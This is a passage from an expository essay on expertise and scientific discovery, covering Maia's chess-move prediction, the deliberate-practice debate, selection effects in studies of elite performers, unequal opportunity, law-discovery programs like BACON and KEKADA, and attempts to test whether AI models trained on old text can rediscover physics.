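The same paper introduced Maia, which uses a network like AlphaZero's but learns from human games instead of self-play. It is trained to predict the moves people made, including their mistakes. Each of its nine versions was trained on players of a different strength and was best at predicting players near that level. Accuracy ranged from 46%, when the version for the strongest players predicted the weakest, to over 52%. A position has more than 30 legal moves on average, so this is far better than guessing,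 but Maia still mispredicted about half the moves.

Adding tree search made Maia's predictions worse, which suggests that people look ahead differently from AlphaZero, perhaps by following one or two lines and overlooking some replies. Maia's input also includes the previous six moves by each player, which may help because people often continue with a plan even after the position has changed.

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine versions with a single model that takes the players' skill into account. Its developers trained it on 169 million games, partly so that its predictions would change more consistently from one level to the next. Maia's developers have also trained versions of it further on individual players' games. These versions predicted their player's moves better than the general one did, and could help identify who had played a given set of games. A player's style is therefore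 regular enough for a program to learn it from examples, without anyone describing it.

Maia copies some human weaknesses but perhaps not all of them. Chess players tend to overlook certain good moves, such as retreats, moves at the edge of the board and quiet moves when a capture is available. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared Maia with Leela and found that Maia clearly favored captures and checks and made fewer moves on the flanks, but did not avoid backward moves more than Leela did. The test was rough because it counted how often each program made such moves without checking whether Maia missed the good ones. Maia was also playing in an unusual setting, as part of a team with another program.

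Even a perfect Maia would reproduce a player's choices but not the thinking behind them. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not explicitly model the cognitive processes behind a decision, and reports that a method designed to represent them improved prediction by 25%. If that result holds up, Maia may mispredict some moves because it does not model how people reach them.

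Suppose a grandmaster always retreats her bishop in a certain kind of position. AlphaZero might choose the same move after examining 100,000 positions, and Maia might predict it from the hundreds of times she has played it before. A program like CHREST would try to identify the pattern she recognised. All three would arrive at the same move. If a slight change to the position then fooled her, AlphaZero would be the most likely to find the best move and Maia might be the best at predicting hers, but only an accurate model of how she recognises the pattern would explain her mistake.

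### Where chess stops being a guide to research

AlphaZero could learn so much without human help because chess has fixed rules and a clear result. The rules define every legal move, so the network can give each one a probability. They also determine the position that follows each move, so the search can look ahead. Each game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and training can use that result to correct the network's evaluations.

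A researcher has no complete list of possible next steps, and inventing a new one may be the main achievement, as it was when Faloon thought of running times. A biologist can't work out an experiment's result by applying a rule and has to run the experiment, which may take months. The result can also be hard to score, since a failed experiment may still reveal something important, and scientists may disagree for decades about a theory's value. Einstein took about eight years to go from his first ideas about gravity to general relativity. If that counts as one game, nobody could play enough games to learn as AlphaZero did.

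Stored patterns may also help less when a problem is really new. Chess masters lose most of their memory advantage on random boards because few of the patterns are familiar. Scientific problems are rarely that unfamiliar, and a physicist can often use mathematics from one field in another. But the experiments on chess memory measure how well people use patterns they already have, and provide little evidence about how anyone finds the first useful pattern in a new field.

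Some parts of research resemble chess in having clear successes and failures that a program can learn from. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a program can practise proving theorems. Programs that rediscover scientific laws have a similar advantage when people choose the data and define what counts as a good answer. But programs can't learn from this feedback which theorems or laws are worth looking for.

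## Practice, opportunity and the path to world-class performance

Steve Faloon and London's taxi drivers acquired their skills through long practice. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer proposed in 1993 that expert performance in general is acquired this way, and that the more hours of deliberate practice people accumulate, the better they perform. Their model case is the music lesson. A teacher hears that a student rushes a difficult passage and assigns an exercise to correct this, and the student repeats the exercise at home, listening for the mistake. Playing familiar pieces for pleasure doesn't count as deliberate practice, because it isn't aimed at a weakness.

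The theory also offers reasons why so few people reach the top. Deliberate practice isn't much fun in itself, and it requires teachers, equipment and free time, which someone has to pay for. It also demands so much concentration that people can sustain only about four hours a day. A late starter therefore can't easily catch up with ambitious rivals who already practice near that limit.

### Violinists and their hours

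The best-known evidence comes from a study at a music academy in West Berlin. Researchers compared ten violin students who professors thought could become international soloists, ten good students, and ten who were training to be music teachers. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone for each year since they took up the violin. By these estimates, the best group had practised for an average of 7,410 hours by age 18, the good group for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420.

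In *Outliers* (2008), Malcolm Gladwell turned the best group's average practice hours by age 20 into the popular "10,000-hour rule". Ericsson objected that about half of that group had not reached 10,000 hours by then, and that its members were promising students rather than finished soloists.

The violinists' recollections can't show that practice caused the differences. A child who improves quickly gets more praise and better teachers, and so has more reason to practise. The interviews were also not double-blind, so expectations about who should have practised most may have influenced the estimates.

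Macnamara and Maitra repeated the study with a double-blind procedure in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (2019). They compared three groups of 13 violinists. By age 20, the least accomplished group had practised for about 6,000 hours, while the good and best groups had each practised for about 11,000. Practice explained 26% of the variance in skill, compared with 48% in the original study. It distinguished the least accomplished players from the others, but no longer the best from the good.

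### How much practice explains in different fields

In *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014), Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined 157 results from more than 11,000 people. Practice explained 12% of the variance in performance overall, but the share differed widely between fields.

| Field | Variance explained by practice |
|---|---:|
| Games | 26% |
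| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | under 1% |

A later correction changed these figures slightly but not the pattern. Practice also explained more in predictable activities, such as running (24%), than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aircraft (4%).

Research is closer to the aircraft emergency than to running, so we might expect hours of practice to explain little of the difference between scientists. But the figure for professions comes from few studies, and practice is hard to define in a job where people learn mostly by doing the work. A violinist can repeat a passage fifty times in an afternoon and hear each mistake, while a scientist may wait three years to learn whether a project was a good idea and may never learn whether a rejected one would have been better. The low figure could therefore mean that practice matters little,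 or that few professionals get the kind of practice Ericsson had in mind.

Ericsson's main reply was that Macnamara and her colleagues had counted many activities that are not deliberate practice. He defined deliberate practice as training that a teacher or coach designs for the individual, with a specific goal and immediate feedback. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice on the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) reanalysed the results for practice that came closer to this definition. Practice explained 29% of the variance in performance, or 61% after they corrected for unreliable measurement.

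This correction takes the share of variance explained and divides it by the reliability of each measure, meaning how consistent its results are. For example, if estimates of practice have a reliability of 0.6 and measures of performance have one of 0.8, 29% becomes about 60% (0.29 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8)). The result depends heavily on the assumed reliabilities. The correction also only accounts for random errors. If successful players tend to overestimate how much they practised as children, even the 29% is too high.

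Macnamara, Hambrick and Moreau (2016), in *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?*, responded to an earlier version of Ericsson's criticism, which they said contained contradictions. The replication with violinists also tested his definition. Teacher-designed practice explained no more of the variance than solitary practice did, and the violinists considered it less relevant to improving. These results are awkward for Ericsson, whose 1993 study measured solitary practice.

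Even a perfect record of practice hours would not show what people learned in them. After about 100 hours, Faloon had a retrieval structure and the woman who got stuck at 18 digits did not. An analysis based only on hours would count their practice as equal and attribute the difference in their performance to something other than practice, although they differed in what they had learned to do.

### Different returns from the same practice

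Some people also need far more practice than others to reach the same level. Macnamara (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, cites a study by Gobet and Campitelli in which chess players needed between 3,016 and 23,608 hours to become masters. At three hours a day, that is less than three years for the fastest and more than 21 for the slowest. The slowest player may have trained much less effectively, started later or had less ability to begin with. Whatever the cause, total hours are a poor guide to whether someone has become a master.

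The deliberate practice theory predicts that genetic differences matter less as people practise more, because training overcomes people's initial limits. *Testing the Deliberate Practice Theory* (Ullén, 2024) examined this prediction in 6,471 twins, who reported their lifetime hours of music practice and took a test of how well they could tell musical sounds apart. Genetic differences explained half of the variance in scores on average, and a larger share among people who had practised more.

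Genes accounted for about the same amount of variation however much people had practised, while other sources accounted for less among those who had practised more. Suppose genes and everything else each contribute 50 units of variance. If practice reduces the non-genetic variance to 30, heritability rises from 50% to 62.5% (50 out of 80), although genes have no more effect than before.

*Practice Does Not Make Perfect* (Mosing and colleagues, 2014), an earlier Swedish study, compared identical twins who had practised music for different amounts of time. The twin who had practised more was no better at telling musical sounds apart. Genes also influenced how much people practised, so the correlation between practice and skill is probably due partly to genes that affect both.

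Both studies tested listening, however, and nobody learns to play a violin concerto without practice, whatever their genes. The twin results are strong evidence against the claim that enough practice makes genetic differences irrelevant to musical listening, but much weaker evidence about how people learn to play.

Practice explained 18% of the variance in performance across sport as a whole, but Macnamara's analysis put the figure at only 1% among elite athletes. This must be partly because elite athletes have all practised a great deal. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes this lack of variation as a lurking threat to research on experts. Practice could be essential to all of them and still explain almost none of the differences between them, as with the students who all knew Faloon's code.

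### Early stars and adult stars

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 international top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, chess players and composers, and concluded that early and later top performers are nearly 90% different people. If fast early progress and many hours of practice were enough to reach the top, we might expect most of a field's best adults to have been among its best children.

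In Olympic sports, 18% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors later did so as seniors, and 28% of international seniors had been international juniors. Güllich and colleagues combine the two shares like this:

overlap = p / (1 + p × (1 − r) / r)

where p is the share of juniors who succeed as seniors and r is the share of successful seniors who had succeeded as juniors. Suppose there are 1,000 international juniors. Of these, 180 become international seniors. If those 180 are 28% of all international seniors, there must be about 643 seniors in total, of whom 463 were never international juniors. The two groups together contain 1,463 people, and the 180 who belong to both are 12.3% of them. (Güllich and colleagues give 13%, presumably because they used unrounded shares.)

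The same numbers show that junior success strongly predicts senior success. Suppose the 1,000 juniors are the top 1% of 100,000 young athletes. About 180 of them reach the international level as adults, compared with fewer than 5 in every 1,000 of the other 99,000, an odds ratio of about 47. Güllich and colleagues report a ratio of 49 from seven real samples totaling 1.8 million athletes. Most senior internationals still come from the larger group because it is 99 times the size. The computer scientist Alex Dimakis, in a post excerpted on Bubbles, accused the article of a base-rate fallacy on this point but acknowledged that it reports the juniors' advantage.

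The overlap also depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. For chess, Güllich and colleagues followed 77 players who had been in the world's top ten for their age before they turned 14, and traced the early rankings of 26 players who had been in the adult top ten. New children enter the youth rankings every year, while an adult can stay in the top ten for a decade. Even if all 26 adults had been among the 77 children, the overlap would have been only 34% (26 out of 77), and the two groups would have counted as 66% different by the article's measure.

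### Slower starts among the very best

Güllich and colleagues also claim that, among adults who are already outstanding, the very best tend to have started more slowly than those just below them. They compared 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 scientists who were nominated but never won. In the early part of the 28 years before the award or nomination, the laureates ranked lower for citations. A separate study compared 45 German laureates with 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award. The laureates had been less likely to win a scholarship as students and had taken longer to become full professors.

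World-class athletes also began their main sport later than national-class athletes and practised it less. They had spent more time on other sports, on average two over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Similarly, Nobel laureates had more experience in other disciplines and outside science than scientists with only national honours. The differences in breadth of experience ranged from 0.39 to 0.58 standard deviations across sport, science and music. At half a standard deviation, the average world-class performer has more varied experience than about 69% of the comparison group, which is a clear difference between the groups but only weakly predicts how well any one person will perform.

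The chess comparison covers only 15 players who had ranked in the world's top three and nine who had ranked fourth to tenth. On average, the top-three group's ratings were 48 points higher at their peak but 62 points lower at age 14. A player rated 62 points above an opponent can expect to score about 59% against them. If ratings at 14 vary by about 100 points within each group, chance alone would often produce a gap of 40 points or more between groups this small.

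Even the slower starters were very good early. Güllich and colleagues cite the former world chess champion Viswanathan Anand as someone who was less remarkable in his youth, but a reader of The Common Reader pointed out that he was playing for India's senior national team at 15 and won the national championship at 16. Güllich and colleagues also acknowledge that many world-class adults practised a lot and outperformed most of their peers when young.

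The results for laureates have other possible explanations too. The citation comparison lines scientists up by years before their award or nomination instead of by age, so the two groups may have been at different career stages. Nobel committees also reward particular discoveries. Someone who spends ten years on a problem that nobody else takes seriously will have few citations at first, and more if the problem turns out to be important. A slow start in citations could then result from choosing an unusual problem rather than from slowly developing ability.

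### The collider objection

The most serious criticism is about how people get into a sample of outstanding performers. When two factors both influence an outcome, called a collider, studying only cases selected on that outcome can create or distort a relationship between the factors. Downey's *Jumping to Conclusions* explains this with height and jumping ability, which are unrelated in the general population. A short person who can't jump is unlikely to play competitive volleyball, so the short people who do play tend to be good jumpers. Height and jumping ability are therefore negatively correlated among players. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) raised the same problem about the *Science* article, noting that short players seem to do well in the NBA.

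The researcher Michel Nivard made the argument in a short note on the research archive Zenodo. In his simulations, early and adult performance are positively related in the population but negatively related among elite performers. He calls the negative relationship "the mechanical consequence of selection" in a passage quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias*.

The table shows how this could happen with 300 made-up athletes. A third of them were weak as juniors, a third average and a third strong.

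| Level as a junior | Ordinary adult | National-class adult | World-class adult |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Strong | 10 | 30 | 60 |

Suppose that 300 athletes are split evenly into strong, average and weak juniors, and that 60% of the strong juniors become world-class, compared with 30% of the average and 10% of the weak. A study includes world-class adults only if they were at least average as juniors, and national-class adults only if they were strong juniors. Its sample contains 30 average juniors, all of whom became world-class, and 90 strong juniors, of whom 60 did. In this sample, an average start looks better than a strong one, although among all 300 athletes the strong juniors were twice as likely as the average ones to become world-class.

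But the reversal depends on how the study selects people. Suppose it includes every national-class and world-class adult, regardless of how well they performed as juniors. Then 60 of the 100 world-class adults were strong juniors, compared with 30 of the 100 national-class adults. So in this example, early strength is still a good sign when people are selected only for their adult performance.

A commenter at The Common Reader also draws this distinction, and says that Güllich and colleagues wrongly selected on both early and adult success. That criticism applies to their overlap calculation, which combines studies that follow young stars forward with studies that trace adult stars back. But their comparisons of world-class with national-class athletes, and of laureates with nominees, group people by adult achievement, so Nivard's argument doesn't necessarily explain the slower starts.

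Early success could still affect who enters those comparisons. A young athlete who wins junior medals may get a place in a funded squad and stay in the sport long enough to become a national-class adult, while an equally good athlete without the medals may have to get a job. The records of national-class adults would then contain too many early stars, as in the first version of the example. In science, early scholarships and prizes may also help people win later honours, which would fill the comparison group with fast starters.

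*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, extends the objection with simulations and with data that follow chess players and athletes over time. It argues that selection alone can make a helpful factor look useless or harmful among world-class adults, because few people reach that level, many factors help them get there, and they take different routes. The patterns also depend strongly on how narrowly a study defines the elite. This matters especially for the chess comparison, where the line falls between third and fourth place in the world and moving one or two players across it could change the result.

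Another reader of The Common Reader suggests that anyone who becomes outstanding after a late start may have to be more talented than those who started early. If so, late starters would be overrepresented at the very top even though starting late had held them back. A parent who took this as a reason to delay their child's start would hold the child back without making the child more talented.

Güllich and colleagues address two possible statistical objections, restriction of range (comparing people who are all similar) and regression to the mean (the tendency for extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again). They argue that neither can explain the negative relationship between early and peak performance, or why practice has opposite effects among juniors and world-class adults. This is mostly right, because both problems usually weaken a relationship without reversing it. But their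 reply doesn't address selection on both early and adult success, which can reverse a relationship.

### What follows for training

The finding that most adult stars were not junior stars still holds despite all this, because it only describes who reached the top. A programme that admitted only international juniors would therefore miss 72% of future senior internationals.

The slower starts of world-class adults may also accurately describe the people in these samples, but the evidence doesn't establish that a slower or broader start makes anyone better. Güllich and colleagues suggest it might, because people who try several fields may find one that suits them better, learn how to learn, or avoid injury and burnout. These ideas are reasonable, but none has been shown to cause the pattern. Yet RPTU's *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, a press release from Güllich's university, quotes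 him advising against specialising too early and recommending support for young people in two or three disciplines.

Evidence that follows the same people over time is more useful here, because stable differences in talent between people can't explain changes within one person's career. Güllich and colleagues cite an analysis of scientists, film directors and artists whose most successful periods tended to come after several years of more varied work. But people might stop exploring once they find a good idea, in which case exploring helped them by leading to the idea rather than by improving their ability.

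An experiment would be better still. Several sports academies could randomly choose some of their juniors to spend two sessions a week on another sport. If 18% of juniors normally reach senior international level, the academies would need about 1,000 juniors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 23%. No such experiment is possible for Nobel prizes, because they are far too rare.

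### People who never get the chance

All of these studies concern people who entered a field, so they leave out anyone who could have been outstanding but never started. There may be many such people. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked data on 1.2 million American inventors to tax records to examine the income of the families they grew up in. About 8 in every 1,000 children from the richest 1% of families became inventors, ten times the rate among children from the poorer half.

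Differences in early ability explain only part of the gap between richer and poorer children in how likely they are to become inventors. Among children in New York City, mathematics scores at about age eight accounted for less than a third of the gap. Even among the children with the highest scores, those from rich families were much more likely to become inventors. Scores at eight already reflect some of the advantages of a richer home, so opportunity probably explains more of the gap than this comparison suggests.

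Bell and colleagues think contact with inventors during childhood is an important part of the explanation. Among adults living in Boston, those who had grown up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to hold patents in computing, and those from Minneapolis, where many companies make medical devices, were especially likely to hold patents in that field. Better schools or a generally more ambitious upbringing wouldn't easily explain such specific differences. Girls were also more likely to patent in a field later if they grew up near women who had done so, while growing up near male inventors had no such effect. Children may learn from these adults which careers exist, or find a mentor among them.

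If women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families, the United States would have about four times as many inventors. The calculation assumes that extra inventors wouldn't compete for the same ideas, jobs and funding, so it probably overstates the increase in invention. It is also based on patents, most of which are far less significant than a Nobel-level discovery.

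In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) studied people much closer to that level. They traced the careers of people who competed between 1981 and 2000 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for each country's best secondary school students. Each additional point out of 42 was associated with about 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.5% more citations later. Someone who scored 20 points more could therefore expect about 67% more publications (1.026²⁰ = 1.67).

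This result also bears on the argument about early stars, because it suggests that a slower start is not an advantage, at least in mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule followed people who were all exceptional at 18 or younger, without selecting them for adult success. Even within this group, higher early performance predicted more research, as it did in the study of mathematically precocious youth.

But participants from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematical papers than participants from high-income countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. Some of them may have chosen better-paid work, so their talent was not necessarily wasted. The comparison may also understate the loss, because a student who scores 30 after two years of training at a poorly equipped school may well have more potential than one who scores 30 after years of expert coaching.

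Opportunity is probably easier to reproduce than most other components of talent. A university can pay for a medallist's doctorate, or a city can introduce children to working inventors, without knowing how either group thinks. If opportunity largely explains the gaps found by Bell et al. and by Agarwal and Gaule, such measures could produce more exceptional researchers long before anyone can explain what makes them exceptional.

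## Programs that rediscover scientific laws and theories

Studies of practice and opportunity don't explain how a talented child who gets a good mentor and a funded doctorate goes on to discover something. Newell and Simon proposed that scientists make discoveries by searching, much as the thief searches for the combination of a safe. A search has a starting point, a set of allowed steps, and a test for recognising success. For a scientist looking for a law, the steps are ways of building new formulas from old ones, and the test is whether a formula fits the measurements.

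In 1988, the psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar argued that science involves two searches, one through possible hypotheses and one through possible experiments, and that each guides the other. They gave people a programmable toy vehicle and asked them to work out what its repeat key did. The number typed after "repeat" set how many of the previous instructions the toy would repeat once, so after "forward, left, fire, repeat 2", the toy turned left and fired again. Most people first guessed that the number set how many times the toy would repeat something. Small adjustments to that guess don't lead to the right answer, because the number plays a different role in each. Some people found the right role by thinking up a new hypothesis, and others by running experiments without any definite hypothesis until they saw the pattern.

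### How BACON finds Kepler's third law

Pat Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow wrote a series of programs called BACON, which they described in their 1987 book *Scientific Discovery*. BACON takes a table of measurements and looks for a combination of them that stays constant. In simplified form, it uses three rules:

- If a quantity has nearly the same value in every row, report it as a law.
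- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one quantity rises as another falls, multiply them.

The table below shows the distances of four planets from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, and the time each takes to orbit it, in years. BACON adds the last three columns.

| Planet | Distance, D | Period, P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
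| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies these two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies them as well and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. The cube of a planet's distance is therefore proportional to the square of its period, which is Kepler's third law.

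With two quantities, a program could find the law by trying every combination. With six quantities, each raised to a whole-number power from −3 to 3, there are 7⁶, or 117,649, combinations. BACON avoids most of them by using each trend in the table to choose what to try next. Later versions handled more quantities by varying two at a time and holding the others constant, and rediscovered Ohm's law and the ideal gas law.

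People can find Kepler's third law from data, as BACON does. In 1990, Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 students the planetary data without explaining what the numbers stood for, and four of them found the law in a single laboratory session. Kepler published a wrong answer to the same question in 1596 and found the right one in 1618. The four students are unlikely to have been far more talented than Kepler, so most of his difficulty probably came before he had a table of the right two variables.

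### Following up surprises

Unlike BACON, KEKADA, which Deepak Kulkarni and Simon published in 1988, can choose experiments. They based it on the work of the biochemist Hans Krebs, who discovered in 1932 how the liver makes urea. The historian Frederic Holmes had used Krebs's laboratory notebooks to reconstruct the research in detail.

Krebs and his assistant Kurt Henseleit put slices of liver in solutions of various substances and measured how much urea the slices produced. Most of the substances had little effect, but adding the amino acid ornithine along with ammonia increased urea production sharply, which Krebs hadn't expected.

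KEKADA starts with some knowledge of chemistry and predicts the outcome of each experiment it proposes. A person then types in the result that Krebs obtained. If the result is far from the prediction, the program switches to investigating it. It proposes experiments to find out whether related substances have the same effect, whether the amount matters, and whether the substance gets used up. In this way, KEKADA took a path broadly similar to Krebs's and reached his conclusion that ornithine takes part in a cycle. The liver converts it into another amino acid, which then splits into urea and ornithine again.

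Kulkarni and Simon wrote KEKADA's rules after studying Krebs, so some of the program's resemblance to him is built in. But most of the rules are general enough to make sense in other laboratories, and they describe step by step something people often attribute to intuition.

To test how well this picture fits ordinary research, Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories in the early 1990s and recorded their meetings. More than half of the results were unexpected. The scientists usually blamed their methods first, and looked for a new explanation when the unexpected result recurred. Much of the reasoning took place among colleagues, who challenged each other's interpretations or offered analogies. Most analogies came from similar genes or organisms, and very few from distant fields.

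Dunbar's findings support KEKADA's emphasis on surprise, but a laboratory in which half of the results are surprising can't make each of them its next project. Its scientists have to guess which surprises come from mistakes, such as a dirty test tube, and which are worth a year's work. Those guesses depend partly on research taste.

### Who chose the columns?

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter raised the main objection to these programs in 1992. They argued that forming a representation of a problem, which includes deciding what is relevant and how to describe it, is a central part of thinking. BACON's programmers had already done this by giving it the right two variables as clean numbers. Kepler had to find those variables among a mass of other ideas. He had tried to explain the spacing of the planets by fitting the five regular solids between their orbits, and he published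 his third law in a book about cosmic harmony.

Extra columns wouldn't be much of a problem for BACON, since a table listing 20 properties of each planet would have only 190 pairs to check. The task is much harder when the right column doesn't exist yet. Astronomers observe a planet's direction in the sky, and could calculate its relative distance from the Sun only after Copernicus had put the Sun at the centre. The distances in column D therefore already depend on a major change in scientific theory.

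Langley, Simon and their colleagues reasonably answered part of this by saying that scientists inherit their variables too. Copernicus published his estimates of the planets' relative distances from the Sun in 1543, before Kepler was born, so for this one step BACON starts where Kepler could have started. The researchers presented BACON as an account of how people find laws in data, and treated finding problems and representations as further kinds of problem solving.

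BACON can also create some variables itself. Suppose its table lists three wires and two batteries by name, along with the current for each combination. With the first battery, the currents through the wires are 2, 4 and 6. BACON assigns these numbers to the wires as values of a hidden property. With the second battery, the currents are 3, 6 and 9, each 1.5 times the wire's hidden value. The program has in effect introduced electrical conductance, which wasn't in the table. But the programmers decided that the table should cover wires, batteries and currents.

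Simon also thought that people find new representations by searching. In 1990, he and Craig Kaplan studied a puzzle that asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. Most people start placing dominoes and can go on failing for hours. The missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. People solved the puzzle faster when the squares had paired labels such as "bread" and "butter", and noticing what stayed the same across failed attempts also helped them. This makes a change of representation less mysterious, although the colours were already visible on the board, unlike the curvature of spacetime that Einstein had to conceive.

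More recent programs start from less processed data. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) reports that neural networks can recover both the concepts and the equations of important theories in the history of physics. Langley acknowledged in 2000 that people still contributed much to the results of discovery programs by formulating the problem, preparing the data and picking out the interesting output.

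### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

If programmers are supplying too much, an alternative is to supply only raw data and let a large network find its own representation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to predict where planets would be next, using 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position.

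To find out whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity, they trained it further on a new task. They supplied the true gravitational force at a small sample of points, and the network had to predict the force elsewhere. According to Newton, the force F between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The network's predictions were poor, though a few examples should have been enough if it had been using this law to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues then used symbolic regression, a modern relative of BACON that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find out what law the predictions followed. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and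 velocities, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law all five times.

They also ran a small test on the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, then had to predict the force at the rest. Most of each model's predictions were poor. All three models can recite Newton's law, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers they had to predict as forces, so the test measured whether they would think of gravity unprompted. Newer models might do better.

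*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found some reasons for the network's failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It never learned this very accurately. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead, and added noise during training so the network would learn to correct small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network could see.

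With 100 past positions, they could read the shape of the planet's ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, while information about force was less accurate. With only two positions, it was the other way round. The reason is that, over a short time step,

next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet moves from position 10 to position 12 along a line. Without gravity it would reach 14 next, but it actually reaches 13.9. A network given 100 positions can fit a curve and continue it, but a network given only two has to calculate the missing 0.1 from where the planet is, which amounts to calculating the force.

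The same kind of network can learn a model like Kepler's or like Newton's, depending on how many past positions it uses. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's theory needs exactly two, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it. Their simulations all used the same solar mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. The Kepler-like network, which had the longer memory, also made better predictions, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have rejected the Newtonian one.

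### The Einstein test

Kepler's and Newton's laws are in many textbooks, so a language model that produces them may simply have memorized them. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test to avoid this problem. Developers would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026), Hassabis would consider a model that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all human cognitive abilities.

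People often call this the Einstein test. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) had used the name a year earlier for a proposed test of superintelligence.

The choice of 1911 matters because a model trained on work published by then would already have most of the ingredients of general relativity. Einstein had published special relativity, and Hermann Minkowski had recast it as the geometry of a four-dimensional spacetime. In 1907 Einstein had also published the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. In 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though by only half the amount that his final theory predicts. The mathematics of curved spaces that he later needed had been in print for a decade. The model would still have to connect these ideas and find the right equations, which took Einstein another four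 years and several failed attempts.

Two other approaches avoid old text. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 that researchers test whether models start asking the right questions about recent discoveries that the models should not know about yet. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the specialist terms, so that a model can't solve them by recognising a phrase. But whoever writes such a puzzle does part of the discoverer's work by deciding what to include, as BACON's programmers did.

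### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla has built several models that come close to the starting conditions for such a test. He trained GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900. Assembling the text was difficult. According to his description of one version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the data for the standard model included some later material. He therefore trained a separate model on pre-1900 text only, then trained it further with five passes through a filtered collection of old physics writing.

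Hla also trained versions of GPT-1900 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts answers and training strengthens the kinds that score well. The prompts presented observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model had to reason through why that physics failed. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* lists a physics evaluation score of 0.58 for one version and describes a later version as the best.

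This task is much easier than the one physicists faced. The prompt gives the model the crucial observation, and the training rewards the model for treating it as a contradiction. Physicists in 1900 had to pick it out from hundreds of other puzzling results, most of which had ordinary explanations. Explaining why an old theory fails is also just a first step towards a new one.

GPT-1900's training data ends before special relativity, so reaching general relativity would take two revolutions in physics. Hla's *GPT-1905* was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text ending just before Einstein's 1905 papers, so special relativity and the photon are the natural discoveries to test it on.

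The largest of these projects is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they mention Hassabis's question as a reason for building such models, but Talkie can't be used for his test because its training text extends 15 years past general relativity. They suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the 1942 patent for photocopying.

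So far they have published a test of originality that is much easier than inventing a theory of gravity. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. The models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that the model had some grasp of how to undo an operation.

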